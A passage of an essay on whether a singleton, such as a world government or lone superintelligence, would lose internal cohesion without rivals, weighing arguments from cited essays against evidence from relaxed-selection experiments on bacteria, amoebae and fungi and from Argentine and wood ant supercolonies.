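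Heylighen and Campbell also made a more troubling argument, that human solidarity evolved to suit conflict between groups and comes with hostility to outsiders, so it works against organizing the world as a whole. If they are right, solidarity in a world state might not fade. People could feel it just as strongly for a region, a religion or a department, and treat the rest of the state as the enemy. But Heylighen and Campbell did not think the problem was hopeless. They called for popular education about these mechanisms and a plausible design for a world government that could right injustices without war. Heylighen later became more optimistic, and his *The Global Superorganism* argues that global society becomes more like a single organism as technology and globalization advance.

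Waring and colleagues also discuss how global institutions originate, and part of their reasoning favours a singleton. They argue that selection among rival nations works against cooperation between them, so global institutions would have to develop in spite of it. A singleton that had ended this rivalry would have removed the obstacle, unless its provinces went on competing in the same way. Waring and colleagues also concede that their models leave out foresight, and they mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a global institution that has already emerged.

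*What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, a forum essay by Diego Caleiro, argues in more detail that smaller loyalties would divide a united world. It is a simplified version of an academic article that he was writing with Joao Fabiano. Caleiro compares subgroups to droplets that condense from vapour around any small particle. If a global society banned every kind of favouritism except marriage, favouritism would gather around the family and spread from there. If everyone started out equally willing to cooperate with everyone else, chance would still bring some pairs together more often, and these pairs would find it efficient to keep cooperating. If lasting partnerships were banned, people would gather around natural leaders. The only complete remedy would be to abolish individuals, which Caleiro thinks is too much like the kind of catastrophe that global cooperation was supposed to prevent.

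The examples make it plausible that subgroups would always form, but the essay sets a very high standard for massive global cooperation. It defines this as a state with no strong subgroups that compete aggressively with one another or with the whole. A singleton can have many such subgroups as long as none of them can challenge it. The condensation argument would also have to show that some subgroup would grow strong enough to challenge the singleton, despite everything the singleton did to stop it.

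Palladium's essay takes that further step and concludes that "taking over the world is fatal". It claims that minds and polities are relatively unified only while they act against outside resistance, and that they rapidly become incoherent without it. It argues that the factions of an unrivalled power would have no outside threat to make them cooperate, so each would seek sovereignty for itself, and occasional wars would destroy any values that did not help in winning them. A superintelligent dictator would not escape this incoherence, because either the system would learn to evade him or he would take so much of its conflict into his own mind that he became incoherent himself.

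In the terms used here, this is threat response with a very short time scale, and the essay asserts the speed of the decay without measuring it. Its other main support is that researchers looked for designs that would let an AI system prove it would keep its goals and cooperate with its copies, and ran into limits on what a formal system can prove about itself, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But the lack of a proof that something will stay united is not evidence that it will divide, just as people have long kept promises without being able to prove that they would.

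The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a lone superintelligence would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats that it could not fully model. A commenter suggested that staying a singleton might not be so hard, because the largest fairly coherent powers on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. The post's author accepted that a single top agency might form, but predicted that it would either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate and break up, after which selection would resume among its parts.

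Rome and the British Empire, two of the author's examples of earlier agencies that were supreme in smaller worlds, are weak evidence about a singleton. Britain had powerful rivals throughout its imperial history, so its decline can't show what the absence of rivals does. The prediction that a singleton would break up also leaves out the possibility that it would stagnate but stay united.

### Whether anything else could do the work

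The premise that nothing can replace competition is the hardest to defend, because a single adequate substitute would refute it. Heylighen and Campbell list four means of social control within a group. Neighbours can watch one another, people can restrain themselves because of moral or religious beliefs, officials can enforce laws, and markets can make greed unprofitable. None of these needs an outside enemy, though each has a weakness. Mutual watching works best in small groups. Shared beliefs split into heresies as they spread. Laws have loopholes, and no state can put a police officer next to every citizen. Markets depend on the other three to stop people from breaking their agreements.

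Caleiro adds that the will to punish may disappear. He knows of no credible account in which altruism evolves and stays stable without some aggression towards outsiders or cheaters. Yet he expects an increasingly kind society to find aggression abhorrent, stop punishing cheaters and eventually succumb to them. This could happen, but such a society could also use milder penalties, such as fines or exclusion from future benefits. Or it could reward cooperators instead, a solution Caleiro considers but suspects would fail.

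Others besides Wilson propose deliberate choice as a substitute. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, a peer-reviewed survey, concludes that deliberate innovation and choice have been quite important in human history compared with random variation and natural selection. It recommends using policy to escape the effects of blind selection. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* goes further and argues that life on a planet can develop beyond a certain point only if its inhabitants intend it to. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical preprint on AI, argues that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines, because people choosing which AI systems to copy may choose docile and obedient ones. It accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become very dangerous.

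These proposals have the same weakness as Wilson's, since the people or machines that choose may stop wanting what is good for the whole. Error correction may depend less on anyone's motives. A commenter on the *Brief Chat* argues that a lone AI could watch for the first traces of internal competition and correct its own errors extensively. For example, it could keep many copies of its original goals, compare each part of itself with them, and restore any part that had changed. The programs making these comparisons could also change, but they could check one another in the same way, so a fault would go unnoticed only if enough of them failed together.

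## What happens to costly cooperation when selection is relaxed

If competition with rivals has kept a group cohesive, losing the rivals is a case of relaxed selection. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines this as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had been important in maintaining a trait. For example, selection on eyesight relaxes in a cave with no light, and selection on an animal's defences relaxes where there are no predators.

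A trait may persist after one source of selection on it is removed. Lahti and colleagues treat each source as an arrow with a direction and strength, so the trait's future depends on where the remaining arrows point. We therefore need to know what else acts on a singleton's cohesion before we can say whether it will decay, or how fast.

### Three causes of decay and their speeds

Copying errors damage some genes in every generation. As long as a trait is useful, selection removes most of the damaged copies because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Once the trait is useless, the damage accumulates. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 working copies of a gene breaks in each generation and that broken copies never recover. After t generations, the share that still works is

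(1 − 0.00001)^t

which falls to half after about 69,000 generations. A larger population would not hold out for longer. Lanfear (2014) explains that neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm their carriers, replace the original version of a gene at the rate at which they arise, whatever the size of the population. A population ten times as large produces ten times as many of them, but each has only a tenth of the chance of taking over.

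Complex traits are more fragile. If a trait needs 100 such genes and fails when any one of them breaks, its half-life is only about 690 generations. Lahti and colleagues cite a study of trembling aspens, which can spread without sex. Counts of viable pollen suggested that the clones were losing 0.01% to 0.1% of their sexual fitness per year, which would halve it in roughly 700 to 7,000 years.

A trait can also disappear because its drawbacks now outweigh its benefits. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide by making an altered enzyme that the insecticide can't disable. This enzyme works less well in the nervous system, so resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage where there is no insecticide. Lahti and colleagues call this a constitutive cost, meaning that the animal bears it in every environment. Other drawbacks depend on the environment. Sticklebacks, for instance, grow more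 slowly while developing armour plates in fresh water, but not in salt water.

A trait disappears much faster if it even slightly reduces reproduction. If a gene breaks at the same rate as before, but individuals without the trait leave 1% more offspring, half the population has lost the trait after about 700 generations instead of 69,000.

Cheating spreads in a similar way. If cheaters have a 1% advantage, their ratio to cooperators grows by 1% each generation. Starting from one in a million, they reach half the population when 1.01^t is about a million, after about 1,400 generations. This is slower than the previous case only because it starts with a single mutant, whereas continuing damage keeps producing new ones. Unlike organisms that drop a useless trait, cheaters live partly on their neighbours' contributions, so their advantage may shrink as cooperators become rarer.

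| Cause of decay | Assumptions | Generations until half is lost | Bacteria dividing hourly | People, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | 1 in 100,000 copies breaks per generation, no cost | 69,000 | 8 years | 1.7 million years |
| A cost that no longer pays | Same damage, 1% advantage without the trait | 700 | 4 weeks | 17,000 years |
| Cheating | One cheater in a million, 1% advantage | 1,400 | 8 weeks | 35,000 years |

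The last column applies only to inherited traits, not to customs that people copy from one another.

Biologists used to assume that useless traits decay gradually through accidental damage. Lahti and colleagues conclude that selection against the trait plays a part in most cases where researchers have looked for it, and that the loss can be rapid. In one species of worm, resistance to the toxic metal cadmium fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations after the polluted site was cleaned up, although worms without resistance had probably also moved in. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that when insects and their relatives stop reproducing sexually, females tend to lose their sexual traits more than males do. This seems to be because the unused traits are more likely to harm females, while males may be so rare that selection hardly affects theirs.

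So if the parts of a singleton gave up nothing to stay together, losing its rivals would probably matter very little for a long time. The argument against singletons assumes that the parts do give something up, so the faster rates apply.

### Bacteria with no use for cooperation

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* swarms in groups. When its cells starve, they gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some turn into hardy spores. *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution* (Velicer, Kroos and Lenski, 1998) describes 12 populations that evolved for 1,000 generations in a nutrient-rich liquid, where social behaviour brought no benefit. The populations came to grow 37% faster on average, but all of them partly or completely lost their ability to move as a group and to build fruiting bodies.

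The cells that lost the ability to move as a group probably gained something by it. They can hardly have gained by cheating, since there was no cooperation in the flasks to exploit. Accidental damage is also an unlikely explanation. *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus* (Velicer, Lenski and Kroos, 2002) traced the loss at least partly to mutations in one cluster of genes, which builds the filaments the cells use to move together. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per generation, damage alone would have broken only about 1% of the copies of any one gene in that time.

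A later experiment shows that the outcome depends heavily on what else selection favours. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* (La Fortezza, Rendueles and colleagues, 2022) examined populations of the same species that had swarmed across plates of agar, a jelly. Every two weeks, an experimenter moved a small piece from the leading edge of each swarm to a new plate. The transferred cells never starved, so they never had to build fruiting bodies. After 40 rounds, about a year and a half, the six populations on hard agar still formed about as many fruiting bodies as their ancestor, although three of them made somewhat fewer spores. The six on soft agar had almost entirely lost the ability to form fruiting bodies.

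Selection on fruiting bodies had stopped in both environments, and cells from both had accumulated similar numbers of mutations (an average of 11.7 on hard agar and 14.4 on soft). The likely explanation is that some mutations that help cells swarm on soft agar also disrupt the building of fruiting bodies. Four of the six soft-agar populations had mutations in the same gene, which cells need to build them. Spore production also varied with prey, falling sharply after 18 rounds in populations that fed on one species of bacteria but staying about the same in some that fed on another.

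This result counts against any simple prediction about singletons. The loss of rivals might do little harm by itself, and the damage might come from whatever the singleton gets better at next. For example, a world government that learned to make decisions quickly might drop the slow consultations that kept its provinces loyal, without anyone intending to weaken their loyalty.

Lost cooperation can also return. Max Planck Society's *Watching social behaviour evolve* (2003) describes how Gregory Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu started with *M. xanthus* that had no social behaviour and saw cooperative swarming evolve again.

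### Amoebae among strangers

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is an amoeba that lives alone in the soil until food runs out. Then thousands of cells gather and form a fruiting body in which about 80% become spores. The other 20% die and form a stalk that lifts the spores off the ground. A strain can cheat by contributing less than its share to the stalk. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues found in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that the cells in wild groups are usually so closely related that destructive cheaters should not spread.

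Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) removed this protection. They started 24 lines from a single clone and took each through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, about 290 generations. They began each round by spreading out a million thoroughly mixed spores, so that a cell with a new mutation would mostly have neighbours without it. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) recount the results in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. In 19 of the 24 lines, the evolved cells cheated when mixed with their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and the highest share in any line was 69%. The larger the share of such clones in a mixture with the ancestor, the fewer spores the mixture produced.

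The amoebae built fruiting bodies in every round, so disuse did not cause the loss. But the mutants might have spread because they fed or divided faster, not because they cheated. To test this, Walker and colleagues examined lines from three wild strains that had gone through 30 rounds of equally thorough mixing, with each round lasting only 48 hours, too short for fruiting bodies to form. None of the more than 2,000 clones tested had completely lost the ability to build them, and only 3.1% on average built deformed ones. The comparison is imperfect because the original experiment used a laboratory strain. Still, it suggests that the amoebae lost little of this ability over about 230 generations of disuse, but a great deal over a slightly longer period in which cheating was advantageous.

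*Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity* supports this interpretation with a later experiment on the same kind of amoeba. The experiment controlled how clones grew and dispersed. Cheating mutants spread when relatedness was low, but high relatedness was enough to stop them.

In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept 12 populations at high relatedness and 12 at low relatedness for ten rounds of fruiting. One strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population and three predominated in every low-relatedness one, but cheating did not explain which strains won. Selection in nature had presumably already removed the worst cheaters from these strains, and ten rounds left little time for new ones to arise. The result does not contradict the finding that low relatedness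 helps cheating mutants, but it suggests that the winners in a mixed population are not necessarily the best cheaters.

None of these experiments removed a cohesive group's rivals while leaving everything else unchanged. The bacteria no longer had occasions to cooperate. The amoebae still formed many fruiting bodies on each plate, but the mixing made those bodies more alike, so selection had few differences between groups to act on. The mixing also ensured that a new cheater would be among cooperators it could exploit. A singleton made of nearly identical parts would have no rivals and, at first, hardly any cheaters.

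### A fungal colony without rivals

An experiment on a fungus comes closer to the situation of a singleton. *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of filaments, and its nuclei, which carry the genes, can move through the network. If two colonies fuse, their nuclei share one body and compete to get into its spores. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, kept eight lines of a strain that can fuse and eight of a mutant strain that cannot. Twice a week, they spread about two million spores from each line in a fresh tube, for a total of 31 transfers, or roughly 205 generations.

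In each tube of the fusing strain, the young colonies all merged into one, which then had no rival in its tube. In each tube of the other strain, every spore grew into a separate colony, and these colonies kept competing because those that produced more spores contributed more to the next tube.

Spore production fell in all eight lines with a single colony, on average to a third of the ancestor's level, but did not change significantly in the lines with many colonies. The decline came from cheating nuclei, which contributed less to the growth of the shared body but took a larger share of its spores. They succeeded mainly by reducing the number of spores that cooperators produced, and did not produce many more than before themselves.

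Each line had started from a single spore, so its nuclei were genetically identical apart from new mutations. This matters for the claim that a singleton made of copies would have no internal conflict, because the fungus began as nearly identical copies and mutation alone was enough to produce cheaters. The cheaters also spread faster than the 1% advantage in the table would allow. In one line, they made up 52% of the spores after 31 transfers. A single mutant among two million would have needed an average advantage of about 7% per generation to reach that share, even if it had been there from the start.

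Bastiaans and colleagues then continued the experiment for another ten transfers, and the share of cheaters fell in six of the eight lines. In the line where cheaters had reached 52%, they dropped to 9%. They took over in only one line. When the researchers tested cheaters from two lines, cheaters from the line they had taken over did better than cooperators whether rare or common, while cheaters from the other line had an advantage only when rare. Cohesion thus fell in most of the lone colonies but did not vanish, which is a better outcome than we would expect from the argument against singletons.

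Competition between colonies did not fully protect cooperation. Three of the eight lines with separate colonies also contained types that produced fewer spores when grown alone, and in one line these types reached 53% by the end. Bastiaans and colleagues suspect that these types used enzymes or other substances that leaked from neighbouring colonies, but did not test how well the types competed.

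The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of losing rivals from the effect of mixing, because fusion both eliminated competing colonies and gave every cheating nucleus access to the whole tube's resources. A singleton divided into regions that kept their own resources would also have no rivals, but a cheater in one region could not exploit the others as easily.

### Why some traits persist

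Some traits persist long after they lose their original purpose. According to Lahti and colleagues, ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years and have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom. Yet they still recognize a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, neither resist the venom nor recognize the snakes.

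One possible reason for the difference is that an unused behaviour does the animal little harm. Another is that the brain systems behind it also help the animal find food and mates, so selection on those tasks maintains them. Other traits last because they had more than one function from the start. Some bushcrickets that reproduce without sex no longer need to hear mates, but they have kept their hearing, perhaps because it helps them avoid bats. A singleton's institutions could persist for similar reasons. A tax office that a state set up to pay for wars may continue after the last enemy is gone because it also pays for schools and roads.

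A trait can also become less harmful to the organisms that carry it. In one New England population of potato beetles, one aspect of insecticide resistance was less harmful in 2005 than in 1999, apparently because other genetic changes had compensated for the harm. If a group has time to make cooperation less harmful to its members before its rivals disappear, selection may act less strongly against cooperation afterwards.

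Traits that respond to circumstances can fade and return without any genetic change. Moose that grow up where people have wiped out the predators are less watchful, even when they meet predators as adults. But mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more vigilant. If people's willingness to cooperate in a crisis works the same way, a long peace might make a singleton look less cohesive than it would be in an emergency.

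### Whether policing lasts

Policing can also preserve cooperation, but it too lowers the fitness of the members that do it. If it works so well that hardly any cheaters are left, a member that stops policing avoids this disadvantage and loses nothing. Effective policing therefore tends to relax the selection that maintains it.

Suppose that policing reduces a member's offspring by 0.1%, and that 1 in 100,000 lineages loses the ability to police in each generation. If nothing favours policing in the meantime, half the members will have stopped after about 4,600 generations. If cheaters with a 1% advantage can spread from then on, they need up to another 1,400 generations to do so. In a lone group, this kind of policing would only delay cheating, unless the return of cheaters gave individual members a reason to resume policing.

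DNA repair offers a comparison from biology. Cells use energy and time to check newly copied DNA and correct the errors. Bacteria with broken repair genes, called mutators, mutate much more often than normal. Most of the extra mutations are useless or harmful, but a few are beneficial. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so when a beneficial mutation spreads, the broken repair gene in the same cell spreads with it.

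Mutators took over six of the 12 populations of *E. coli* in Richard Lenski's long-running experiment within 50,000 generations. La Fortezza and colleagues also found a mutator in one of their soft-agar populations of *M. xanthus*. DNA repair can therefore decay even when losing it saves very little energy, because errors sometimes help a lineage adapt quickly. The risk is probably greatest soon after conditions change, when new mutations can bring large gains. A singleton might face a similar risk in the years just after its last rival disappears.

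But mutators accumulate harmful mutations, so any descendants that make fewer errors have an advantage. In at least one of Lenski's populations, later mutations brought the error rate partly back down. This recovery did not need competition from another population, because the lineage with better repair benefited directly.

Policing of cheaters can also last in a lone group if it benefits those who do it, as egg-eating benefits honeybee workers. The fungus may be another case. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that cheaters may have become rarer in some lines because cooperators evolved resistance to them. If so, a resistant nucleus protected its own place in the spores, and the colony benefited as a side effect. Human institutions can do the same by letting inspectors keep part of the fines they collect, but this also gives them a reason to invent offences.

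## Ant supercolonies as a natural experiment

People have accidentally run an experiment on cohesion by moving ants around the world. The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, comes from South America, where its colonies usually measure a few hundred metres at most and have hostile neighbours of the same species. According to ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution*, the species began to reach other continents more than 100 years ago, partly in ships' cargo. Some of the colonies that arrived met hardly any rivals and kept growing, and one stretches along 6,000 km of European coast. If ants need rivals to keep cooperating, that colony should be in decline.

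### From family to supercolony

A typical ant colony is a family of one queen and her daughters. Most of the daughters become workers, which raise the queen's brood and usually have no offspring themselves. The rest become queens and fly off to found colonies of their own. A gene that makes workers more diligent can't spread through the workers, but their sister queens are likely to carry it too, and a colony with diligent workers raises more young queens. The workers' altruism therefore stays under selection as long as the brood they feed are their relatives.

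If the queen has mated with one male, two of her daughters have a relatedness of 3/4. This is unusually high because a male ant has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter. Now suppose that n unrelated queens share the nest, each having mated once, and contribute equally to the brood. Two nestmates are then sisters only one time in n, so their average relatedness is

r = 3/(4n)

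which is 0.075 for ten queens and 0.0075 for a hundred.

Argentine ant queens generally mate inside their home nest rather than flying off, and many stay there. When a nest fills up, a queen and some workers walk a short distance and settle in a new one, which remains part of the same colony. According to ScienceNordic, a colony can expand this way by up to 30 m a year in any direction. Ants move freely between the nests, and workers feed the brood of any queen. After enough mixing, a worker is no more closely related to her nestmates than to an ant from a distant nest.

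Biologists call such a colony a supercolony. Its members recognize one another by a shared odour, which depends mainly on their genes, so they need not have met before. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, calls this kind of group an anonymous society. Societies whose members must know one another individually, such as those of chimpanzees or elephants, rarely exceed 100 members, but anonymous societies have no such limit.

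### The scale of competition

In Hamilton's rule, rb > c, the value of relatedness (r) depends on which ants serve as the comparison, and the ones that matter are those the brood will compete against. A relatedness of zero measured against other ants therefore doesn't necessarily rule out altruism. Suppose a gene makes workers feed larvae more, and the extra ants need territory. The gene becomes more common if they take territory from a neighbouring colony that mostly lacks the gene, but not if they crowd out their own colony mates, which carry it just as often.

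The same ants can therefore have two different values of r. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) reports both for ants from 11 supercolonies beside a road in Argentina. The average relatedness of nestmates was 0.018, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when measured against the rest of their own supercolony. It was 0.304 when measured against the ants of all 11 supercolonies.

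Which figure matters depends on where the competition takes place, and in most real cases it takes place at both levels. Let r be relatedness measured against all the supercolonies, and let a be the share of competition that occurs among colony mates. The ants that a worker's help displaces then have an average relatedness of ar to her, and her effective relatedness to the ants she helps is

(r − ar)/(1 − ar)

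The table applies this to the Argentine figure of 0.304.

| Competition among colony mates | Effective relatedness | Benefit needed for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 24 |
| All | 0 | No benefit is enough |

In *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) could not measure this share, but they expect more of the competition to be between supercolonies when the supercolonies are small. A giant supercolony therefore belongs near the bottom of the table, and a singleton belongs in the last row because its parts can compete only with one another.

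### Argentine ants at home and abroad

For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected ants from 33 sites along 6,004 km of coast between Italy and the Atlantic side of Spain. They put one worker from each of two sites in a small vial for ten minutes and scored the encounter from 0 (no interest) to 5 (a prolonged fight). Ants from 30 of the sites never attacked one another, however far apart they had lived. Ants from the other three sites, all in eastern Spain, never attacked one another either. But when an ant from the 30 sites met one from the other three, a worker died in 235 of 241 trials. The hostility was just as strong 18 months later, when all the workers had grown up in the laboratory under similar conditions.

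These results show that neither supercolony had split, but they are weaker evidence of cohesion, because two ants that leave each other alone both avoid injury. The sacrifice workers make in a supercolony is raising other ants' offspring, and the vial tests did not measure whether they still did that well.

Giraud and colleagues thought that the ants had become peaceful after reaching Europe. They suggested that nests there were so crowded that fighting neighbours did more harm than good, and that selection removed the rarer odours that provoked fights. Pedersen and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the earlier study, later rejected this explanation. They analysed the genes of 1,955 workers from four native and six introduced populations. In three of the native populations, nestmates at first appeared to be related (r up to 0.39), as in ordinary families. But each of these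 samples spanned several supercolonies that hardly interbred. After correction for this, relatedness among nestmates was zero in Argentina too.

The important difference was size. The native supercolonies measured only 25 to 500 m. Moffett concludes that the giant supercolonies are ordinary societies of their species that kept growing because nothing stopped them. If he is right, the ants brought with them a kind of cooperation that had evolved among rivals, and did not need to evolve a new one to live without close rivals.

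Vogel and colleagues measured how long native supercolonies last. They took ants from nests about every 50 m along a 3 km strip of vegetation and tested which ones fought. The fighting tests and the genetic data both divided the nests into the same 11 supercolonies. A 1999 survey of the same strip had found 12 supercolonies, and only one of them was still there in 2005. If they disappeared at a constant rate, about 34% were lost and replaced each year. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single survivor. If the losses were independent, the count is consistent with anything from about 15% to 64% a year.

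At the central estimate, a native supercolony lasts only two or three years, or two or three generations of queens. Because supercolonies turn over so quickly, selection between them has many chances to act.

But turnover filters out cheaters only if supercolonies with more of them fail sooner or found fewer new ones. Vogel and colleagues think that competition between supercolonies probably drives much of the turnover, though they say there was almost no information about why supercolonies disappear. Supercolonies also compete with fire ants, and a flood could destroy one no matter how well its workers did their jobs. It is also unclear where the replacements come from, since new supercolonies were not genetically closer to their neighbours than to distant ones. Selection between native supercolonies is plausible, but nobody in these studies observed a cooperative one outlasting a selfish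 one.

Ants in much of the invaded range clearly face less competition from other colonies of their species. Moffett cites a study in which marked workers spread up to 50 m from a food source in two weeks. The native supercolonies along the road averaged 145 m in length, so more than two-thirds of a typical one lay within 50 m of its ends. For a supercolony 6,000 km long, the share is less than 0.002%. Extra borders inside its range would raise this figure but leave it tiny. Most ants in the giant supercolony will therefore never compete with an outsider of their own species. Pedersen and colleagues add that queens in the invaded range move on foot and most males mate at home, so competition takes place within a few hundred metres. They found no genetic differences between nests at that scale, and concluded that kin selection did little to maintain cooperation there.

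Some introduced supercolonies still have rivals. Near San Diego, the Californian part of the largest supercolony borders three others, and Moffett reports that more than a million ants die each month in battles between two of the colonies. Introduced supercolonies in the southeastern United States are small, as the title of *The diminutive supercolony* (2004) indicates. Moffett attributes this to frequent new arrivals of Argentine ants and to competition from fire ants. Because some introduced ants live near rivals and others don't, comparing how much workers contribute in each group would be more informative than comparing continents.

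### The prediction of a dead end

In *Unicolonial ants* (2009), Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues predict that supercolonies will fail in the long run despite their present success. They argue that workers in a very large supercolony no longer direct their help towards relatives, so selection stops maintaining worker behaviour and it degrades. They compare supercolonies to species that switch to asexual reproduction, which often do well for a while and then die out.

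Worker behaviour could decay slowly as harmful mutations accumulate, or much faster if cheating spreads. Jes Søe Pedersen describes one such cheat to ScienceNordic, a mutant queen who lays only eggs that develop into queens. Other queens' workers raise her daughters, who also lay only queen eggs, and soon there are thousands of them. Eventually the supercolony has no workers left.

Suppose each mutant queen leaves twice as many queen daughters as a normal one. Argentine ant queens live for about a year, so the ratio of mutant to normal queens doubles annually. In a native supercolony with 1,000 queens, one mutant's descendants would take about ten years to make up half the queens. But at the turnover rate Vogel and colleagues estimated, fewer than 2% of supercolonies survive that long. Among a million thoroughly mixed queens, the mutants would take 20 years to reach half, and the giant supercolonies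 have existed for a century.

Turnover might restrain this mutant even if supercolonies died at random. Seven of the 11 native supercolonies showed genetic signs of having recently been very small, probably because a few ants founded them. A founding group made up only of mutants would have no new workers and would soon die, while one with no mutants would thrive. Starting again from a small group can leave cheaters with no others to exploit, as it does when a body grows from a single cell.

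Helanterä and colleagues support the long-term prediction with evidence from the ant family tree. Species that form supercolonies are scattered across the tree on separate twigs. If supercolonies lasted for a very long time and gave rise to new species, whole branches would consist of species that form them. The absence of such branches suggests that each lineage dies out, or returns to ordinary colonies, before it can diversify.

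The prediction implies this pattern, but the pattern has other possible causes. Lineages with supercolonies might be young, or might split into new species more slowly than other ants. A scattered distribution also cannot show what ended a lineage, since disease or a changing climate would leave the same pattern as cheating queens. Even if supercolonies are a dead end, their lineages could take millions of years to die out, which would be little help in predicting whether a singleton will survive its first thousand years.

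### Whether anyone has seen the decay

Moffett knew of no introduced Argentine ant colony that had died out, even after many decades at one site. He added that nobody had shown that great size or having many queens stops the workers of any ant species from functioning as a society. Supercolonies with high genetic diversity also seem to work efficiently, with no fighting between nests.

The giant supercolonies have survived for a century, or about 100 generations of queens. If the queens mixed thoroughly, a cheating type that began as one in a million would have needed an advantage of about 15% per generation to reach half the population by now. The supercolonies' survival is therefore evidence against common and highly successful cheaters, but not against a type with only a 1% advantage, which would still be rare.

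In reality the queens don't mix thoroughly. Males rarely fly more than a few hundred metres. At 300 m a year, a mutation arising in the middle of the European supercolony would take 10,000 years to reach both ends, unless people carried it. Mutant queens might first destroy the nests around them, and normal ants from farther away could then move into the empty ground. Distance could thus divide a single supercolony into many patches that fail and recover separately, which would select somewhat against cheaters even without an outside rival.

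Decay might also be hard to notice. Moffett points to Lanchester's square law, a model of battles in which an army's strength is proportional to the fighting quality of its members multiplied by the square of their number. Workers that fight half as well can make up for it by being 41% more numerous, and workers that are ten times as numerous can match opponents that fight 100 times as well. So Argentine ants could keep defeating other species long after their workers had become poor fighters.

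The most serious reported decline is in New Zealand. *The widespread collapse of an invasive species* (Cooling et al., 2012) reported that Argentine ants had disappeared from about 40% of surveyed sites, and estimated that local populations survived 14 years on average. The cause is disputed, and suggestions include disease, low genetic diversity and a climate that is too cool and wet.

Mutant queens could spread that fast in principle, since 14 doublings would take one mutant among about 16,000 queens to half the population. But they would have had to arise independently at many sites or travel between them. Disease or weather explains scattered losses more easily. Unlike disease or weather, mutant queens would also leave nests crowded with queens and short of workers. Without evidence of such nests, the New Zealand losses give little support to the prediction of a dead end.

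They don't contradict Moffett either. He treats the ants along 900 km of New Zealand's North Island as part of the same colony as those in California and most of southern Europe, because they accept one another when people bring them together. A colony that widespread can lose many local populations and survive.

Corsica may be a better example of splitting. Moffett mentions a population there that seems to be a long-isolated part of the European supercolony and may be developing its own identity. For the split to be complete, its odour would have to change so much that its ants fought those from the rest of the supercolony when they met. Isolation would then have turned one colony into two rivals without any worker cheating.

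### Families inside a supercolony

A supercolony may be less uniform than its peacefulness suggests. In *Linking temporal and spatial scales in the study of an Argentine ant invasion*, Heller, Sanders and Gordon (2006) used 11 years of maps from a reserve in northern California to argue that groups of neighbouring nests, tens of metres across, matter for how the ants spread. Their later work treated such clusters as the real colonies. If ants and food stayed within a cluster, nestmates might be more closely related to each other than to nearby competitors, and selection could favour altruism.

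Moffett objects that the clusters may just reflect where the soil is neither too wet nor too dry, and that nobody has shown that ants refuse to move between them. The genetic differences in the reserve were also as small as those inside native supercolonies. His objections seem strong on the definition of a colony. But selection depends on who helps and competes with whom, and even a little separation could slow the decay of altruism.

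The evidence for hidden families is stronger in *Formica* wood ants, which build mounds in European forests. In *Unicoloniality, recognition and genetic differentiation in a native Formica ant*, Holzer, Chapuisat and colleagues (2006) tested ants from six Swiss populations up to 72 km apart. Ants from different nests in the same population were aggressive in only one of 16 tests, but they inspected strangers for longer than nestmates, and the nests differed genetically. Aggression rose gradually with distance, to an average score of 2.4 between mountain ranges, but stayed far below the 4.9 they showed towards a closely related species. The researchers found no sharp borders like those that divide Argentine ants.

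*Do unicolonial wood ants favor kin?* (Helanterä, 2009) describes later research in which a single supercolony contained several extended families that lived together peacefully, although they seemed to recognize one another as unrelated. This is relevant to Caleiro's argument that smaller loyalties would divide a united world, since distinct groups formed within the supercolony without fighting. The families may even help sustain it. According to AntWiki, an online reference work, local family structure and competition between neighbouring supercolonies could both restore the value of altruism. It also notes that the prediction of a dead end may not apply to some *Formica* species, because their workers can reproduce.

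More recent work shows that a social system can persist after the genes behind it disappear. The University of Oulu's *New ant supergene reveals surprising twist in evolution of social behavior* (2026) summarizes two papers published in 2025. In several *Formica* species, colonies with many queens carry a supergene, a large block of genes that ants inherit together. Hanna Sigeman and colleagues found that two species had lost this supergene completely, but their colonies still had hundreds of queens. Two of its genes had moved elsewhere in the genome and may still help workers accept many queens. Lumi Viljakainen, who led the research group, suggests that a supergene can become a burden as harmful mutations build up in it.

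That is a useful warning against assuming a social system must fail once the mechanism that produced it decays. But it does not test Helanterä and colleagues' prediction, which is about how well workers serve unrelated ants, not how many queens a colony has.

### How far the comparison with a singleton goes

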